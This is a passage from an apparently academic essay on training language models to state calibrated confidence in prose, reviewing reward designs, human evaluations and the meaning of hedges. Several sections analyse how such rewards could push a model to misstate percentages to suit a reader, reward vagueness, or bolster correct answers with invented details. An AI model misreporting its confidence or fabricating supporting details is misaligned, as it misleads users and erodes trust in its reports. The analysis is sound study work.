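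None of these methods trains a model to write ordinary prose that conveys its doubts. Their numbers appear in fixed places, which is convenient for a program. Damani and colleagues, for example, improved accuracy by sampling several answers and weighting each answer's vote by its confidence. The table compares what each method scores, what it needs for training and what the user gets to read:

| Method | What the reward scores | Supervision needed | Resulting text |
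|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | The reader's probability for the correct answer | Questions with answers, plus a commercial model's forecasts to train the surrogate reader | A paragraph with confidence statements, often for several candidate answers |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | The stated confidence alone | Questions with answers | An answer and a number |
| Damani and colleagues (RLCR) | Whether the answer is right, and its stated confidence | Questions with answers | Reasoning, an answer, an analysis of doubts and a number |
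| Lee and Lee | As in RLCR, plus the stated confidence in the reasoning | Questions with answers | Reasoning, an answer and two numbers |
| Puri and colleagues | Several answers and the confidence in each | Questions with one or more accepted answers | Reasoning and a list of answers with a number for each |
| Zhang and colleagues | The confidence in each sentence | A judge's rating of each sentence, based on retrieved evidence | A long text with a number after each sentence |

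## Does a model trained on a stand-in reader inform real people correctly?

Scoring a simulated reader's forecast is useful only if real people would make roughly the same forecast from the text. Band and colleagues checked this with crowdworkers, whose expected calibration error (ECE) when forecasting from the calibrated model's text was close to Claude's. Whether ordinary users would do as well depends on who these crowdworkers were and what they had to do.

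### Who the human readers were

The researchers first sent 117 crowdworkers one trivia question with a paragraph from each of three models. They chose an example with only one sensible reading, and 32 people gave the expected answers. Those 32 took a test of about an hour, also made up of clear cases, and the best 15 went on to the main task. The researchers then dropped five of the 15 and discarded their labels because they agreed with Claude much less than their test results had suggested they would. About ten people therefore supplied the results for all 1,008 questions.

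Their instructions were to read the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew about the answer. The examples in the instructions used only percentages, to avoid suggesting a particular reading of a word such as "likely".

The table shows how well the readers agreed. The confidence columns give correlations. The other two give Cohen's kappa for whether the top answer was right, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

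| Texts from | Confidence: between people | Confidence: people and Claude | Right or wrong: between people | Right or wrong: people and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.886 | 0.626 | 0.850 | 0.739 |
| Starting model | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.842 | 0.748 |
| Factuality RL | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.741 |

People agreed with one another more than with Claude about the calibrated model's confidence. These figures are only a rough guide. Agreement between people was measured on just 5% of the sample, or about 50 questions. The paper also doesn't explain how it computed a correlation for Factuality RL. The evaluation fixes Factuality RL's confidence at 1, and an ordinary correlation with a constant is undefined.

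The figures may also overstate Claude's agreement with people, because the researchers removed the five people who disagreed with it most. These five had perfect results on the test but then fell below a kappa of 0.40, which looks more like carelessness than an unusual way of reading hedges. Even after this selection, the correlation of 0.626 is only moderate. The ECEs can still be similar, because ECE compares averages over groups of texts and doesn't require two readers to interpret each text alike.

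The experiment is good evidence that careful people can recover the stated confidence from a paragraph when asked, but weak evidence about users who skim or who distrust anything a chatbot writes. In the first round, which served as a qualifying test, 85 of the 117 people didn't give the expected answers even for a clear case. Some may have misunderstood the form rather than the paragraphs, but ordinary users aren't screened.

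### What "likely" means

Words are harder to interpret than percentages. The list from Thomas Wallsten's research that Claude used for the biographies has ten phrases, including these:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5% |
| Doubtful | 10% |
| Unlikely | 15% |
| Possible | 30% |
| Toss-up | 50% |
| Good chance | 65% |
| Likely | 75% |
| Almost certain | 95% |

Ten is a small number of phrases for free prose. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) introduces a much larger set of human-rated hedges and criticizes an earlier study for validating its method on only 18 phrases.

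A longer list would still give each phrase one number, and people don't agree on the number. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that individuals differ widely even over "very confident". Suppose a model writes "likely" for claims that are true 75% of the time, and half its readers take the word to mean 60% and the other half 90%. The average reading is 75%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated for an average reader, yet every actual reader is 15 points off. If the loss is 0.3 for refraining and 1 for a wrong answer, the 60% readers refrain, although answering would have an expected loss of only 0.25. The 90% readers are right to answer, but they expect a loss of 0.1 and their average loss is 0.25.

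A simulated reader can easily miss this kind of disagreement. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that many language models interpret such phrases much as people do on average, but their interpretations vary far less. Even the average may be wrong, since *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models gave both positively and negatively worded phrases higher probabilities than people do. A policy trained with such a reader would learn to choose weaker words than people need, leaving them underconfident.

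The 2024 study of perceptions also found that language models tend to confuse a speaker's uncertainty about a statement with their own. In training, this could reward vagueness. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time and has one alternative. Stating 70% gives an average log score of −0.61. A stand-in reader that knows the subject might take "probably" to mean 90% when the answer is right and 50% when it is wrong, which would raise the average to −0.28. The vague word would score better even though an uninformed person learns less from it. Band and colleagues' only safeguard was to tell Claude to ignore what it knew. However, percentages leave little room for this error, and the human results on trivia suggest that it wasn't large there.

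One could instead convert a model's phrases into numbers based on how that model uses them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that conversions fitted to a particular model are more reliable than those based on human usage. These conversions help a program that processes the text, but a person without the conversion table will still take "likely" in its everyday sense. If that sense doesn't match the model's usage, the model has to use different words, and a reward based on the reader's forecasts can train it to do so.

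### What people believe after reading an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested people who had not gone through such a selection. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some read the model's default explanations. Others read versions of three lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from its internal probabilities.

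To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings for which it did. The table gives the ECE:

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

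With default explanations, participants gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 65 to 69% for the matched wording and 75 to 78% for the models' internal confidence. The improvement is somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence. For GPT-3.5, the average ECE over all the boundaries they tried was 0.203, still clearly better than 0.264.

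These results support the aim of decision-based reinforcement learning, since ordinary people formed better estimates when the text conveyed real differences in confidence. But longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A simulated reader that mostly copies out percentages may not share this bias, and if it doesn't, training can't teach the policy to allow for it.

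Better estimates also did not lead to better choices. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants picked their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they picked the same one. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped participants recognize doubtful answers, but they had no better answers to replace them with. Band and colleagues' paragraphs often name rival answers with probabilities, which might help, though nobody has tested this.

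The other useful response to doubt is to check, as the student with the Tay-Sachs handout should at 70%. The way a text presents uncertainty can discourage checking. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for single tokens, for relations and for the whole output. Showing it for tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Showing it for relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. A paragraph full of precise percentages could also discourage checking, even if every percentage is accurate.

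### A reader who discounts every number

A reader can also misinterpret percentages. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a distrustful reader turns a stated confidence $c$ into the belief

$$r = 0.25 + 0.5c$$

She takes 70% to mean 60%, and complete certainty to mean 75%. If a claim has a probability $p$ of being true, a strictly proper score rewards the text most when her belief $r$ equals $p$. The text must therefore state

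$$c = 2p - 0.5$$

as far as possible. The next table compares her with a literal reader of the same text:

| True probability | Best statement for the distrustful reader | Her belief | Literal reader's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

To convey 70% to the distrustful reader, the model has to output 90%. No stated confidence can raise her belief above 75%, so the model outputs 100% for every claim that is at least 75% likely, and no reader can tell a 75% claim from a 99% claim. A reader who takes the same text literally ends up badly overconfident. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for refraining and 1 for a wrong answer, so that a reader should answer only when a claim is more than 80% likely. When the stated confidence is 90% for a claim that is 70% likely, the literal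 reader answers and loses 0.3 on average, while the distrustful reader correctly refrains.

This model is linguistically calibrated, by Band and colleagues' definition, for the distrustful reader on claims between 25% and 75%. The objective rewards the model for the belief its text produces in the reader. This rewards a faithful report, one that states the probability the model's information supports, only if the reader takes statements at face value.

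### Good communication or a false report?

It can be reasonable to fit the text to the reader. A speaker who wants to be understood considers how listeners will take her words, and with verbal hedges she can hardly do otherwise, because "likely" has no meaning apart from how people use it. A model that chooses "very likely" for readers who discount "likely" is just using words as those readers understand them. A doctor who knows that a patient underestimates risks might choose her words in the same way.

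Percentages are different because they have a conventional meaning that anyone can check. A model that writes "I estimate 90%" when its information supports 70% has made a false statement, even if it leads one reader to the right belief. The distrustful reader may also forward the paragraph to a colleague who reads it literally, or compare it with one that the model wrote for someone else.

Faithful reports also let readers learn from experience to trust the model. Suppose the model reports its actual confidence of 70% and the distrustful reader believes 60%. If she keeps track, she will find that such claims are true 70% of the time, and she can learn to trust the number. With the fitted text, the model gives 90%, she believes 70%, and the claims are again true 70% of the time. She was then right to discount the model and has no reason to stop. It therefore seems reasonable to fit verbal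 hedges to readers, but not to distort percentages.

In practice, distorting percentages would have gained Band and colleagues' policy little reward in training, because the stand-in readers mostly copied them out. But this literal reading also prevents the policy from adapting to how real users read. The researchers suggest studying how people and models interpret ambiguous statements, so that future models could tailor their wording to particular groups of users.

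### Training a speaker to be believed when it is right

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal took up the case for fitting text to its audience in *LACIE*, which they base on pragmatics, the study of how people interpret language in context. A speaker model writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a listener model, Mistral 7B, gives its probability of accepting each answer. Anything above the median probability, 0.66, counts as accepted. The researchers then rank the outcomes:

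1. The best outcomes are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong one that it rejects, which count equally.
2. A right answer that the listener rejects is worse.
3. A wrong answer that the listener accepts is worst of all.

They form about 14,000 pairs of answers from this ranking and train the speaker to prefer the better answer in each pair. The ranking depends only on which side of 0.66 the listener's probability falls, so 67% and 99% count the same. A proper scoring rule would score them differently. The speaker therefore learns to separate believable answers from doubtful ones, but has no direct incentive to convey an exact probability.

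The researchers found that the listener's prior knowledge affected its judgments, so they replaced the answer in each text with a placeholder. The listener then had to judge by the wording. Band and colleagues couldn't easily do the same, because their reader has to see which answers a paragraph names.

Five people tested the result in a trivia game in which the answers supposedly came from a teammate. After the researchers excluded questions that the participants could answer themselves, 79 answers from the original Mistral 7B and 78 from the trained version remained. Participants accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model but only 17 from the trained version, and they accepted nearly the same number of right answers from each (31 and 30). The test is small, but it is closer to real use than Band and colleagues' human evaluation, because participants had to decide whether to believe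 an answer without seeing the correct one.

The listener also responded to tone and detail. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model answered "December", stated 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers concede that users may find this manner off-putting. More seriously, the trained model also added more details, while the training checked only whether the answer was correct. Language models often invent such details, and Steyvers and colleagues' results on length suggest that people trust an answer more when it has more text around it. A speaker could therefore learn to support correct answers with false details.

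### Readers who differ, and readers who know something

One text often has to serve several readers. Suppose half the audience reads percentages literally and the other half discounts them by the earlier formula. For a claim that is 70% likely, stating about 73% gives the best average log score. The literal readers then believe 73% and the others 62%, so neither group is calibrated. Training on a varied set of simulated readers would produce this sort of compromise, while training on one reader serves that reader and anyone who reads the same way.

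Steyvers and colleagues averaged each participant's confidence for each of the nine combinations of wording and length, then compared participants. The mean correlation between two people was about 0.55 in both multiple-choice experiments and 0.34 for trivia. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.886 between Band and colleagues' readers, because they are based on averages for each type of explanation. But they suggest that people who haven't been selected for literal reading differ a good deal in how strongly wording affects them.

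Readers who have their own information also need to know what a model's estimate is based on. Suppose a doctor considers two diagnoses equally likely, then examines the patient and arrives at 70% for one of them. A model's text also gives that diagnosis 70%. If the two judgements rest on independent evidence, she should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, which gives about 84%. If both rest on the same test result, she should stay at 70%. She can't tell which case applies from the model's percentage alone, even if it is calibrated.

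The human studies contain little evidence on such readers. Band and colleagues told people to ignore their knowledge, and *LACIE* excluded the questions people knew. Steyvers and colleagues let participants use what they knew, but most knew little about the subjects. Those who rated themselves more knowledgeable were no better calibrated about GPT-3.5's answers (ECE of 0.289, against 0.292 for the rest).

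### Stated confidence and internal confidence

Under a stricter definition of faithful reporting, a model should state its internal confidence, which researchers estimate from its probabilities or from how often it repeats a claim. This can differ from the calibrated figure even when the reader is perfectly literal. Suppose a model names HEXA in nine of ten drafts, but only 70% of the claims it repeats that often are true. A report of its internal confidence would be 90%, but reporting 70% would earn a better expected log score. The 70% is also more useful to the reader, yet it would count as a mismatch by the measure in the 2024 study of whether models faithfully express their intrinsic uncertainty.

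Without special training, stated confidence may reflect neither figure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence that models' confidence statements imitate the language of their training text instead of expressing real uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations sound more certain than the model's internal probabilities warrant. Training on human preferences may favour detailed, convincing explanations, and a model that has committed to an answer may then write whatever fits it.

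The starting model learned its confidence statements from how often claims recurred across drafts, which is one measure of internal confidence. Band and colleagues didn't test whether the model's stated percentages still follow its internal confidence from claim to claim after reinforcement learning. The model could instead have learned rules about types of question, such as stating 70% for questions about obscure genes. Such rules could earn as much reward on trivia as following internal confidence, but they might fail on subjects the training didn't cover. The large calibration error on biomedical questions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because internal confidence can also be too high on unfamiliar material.
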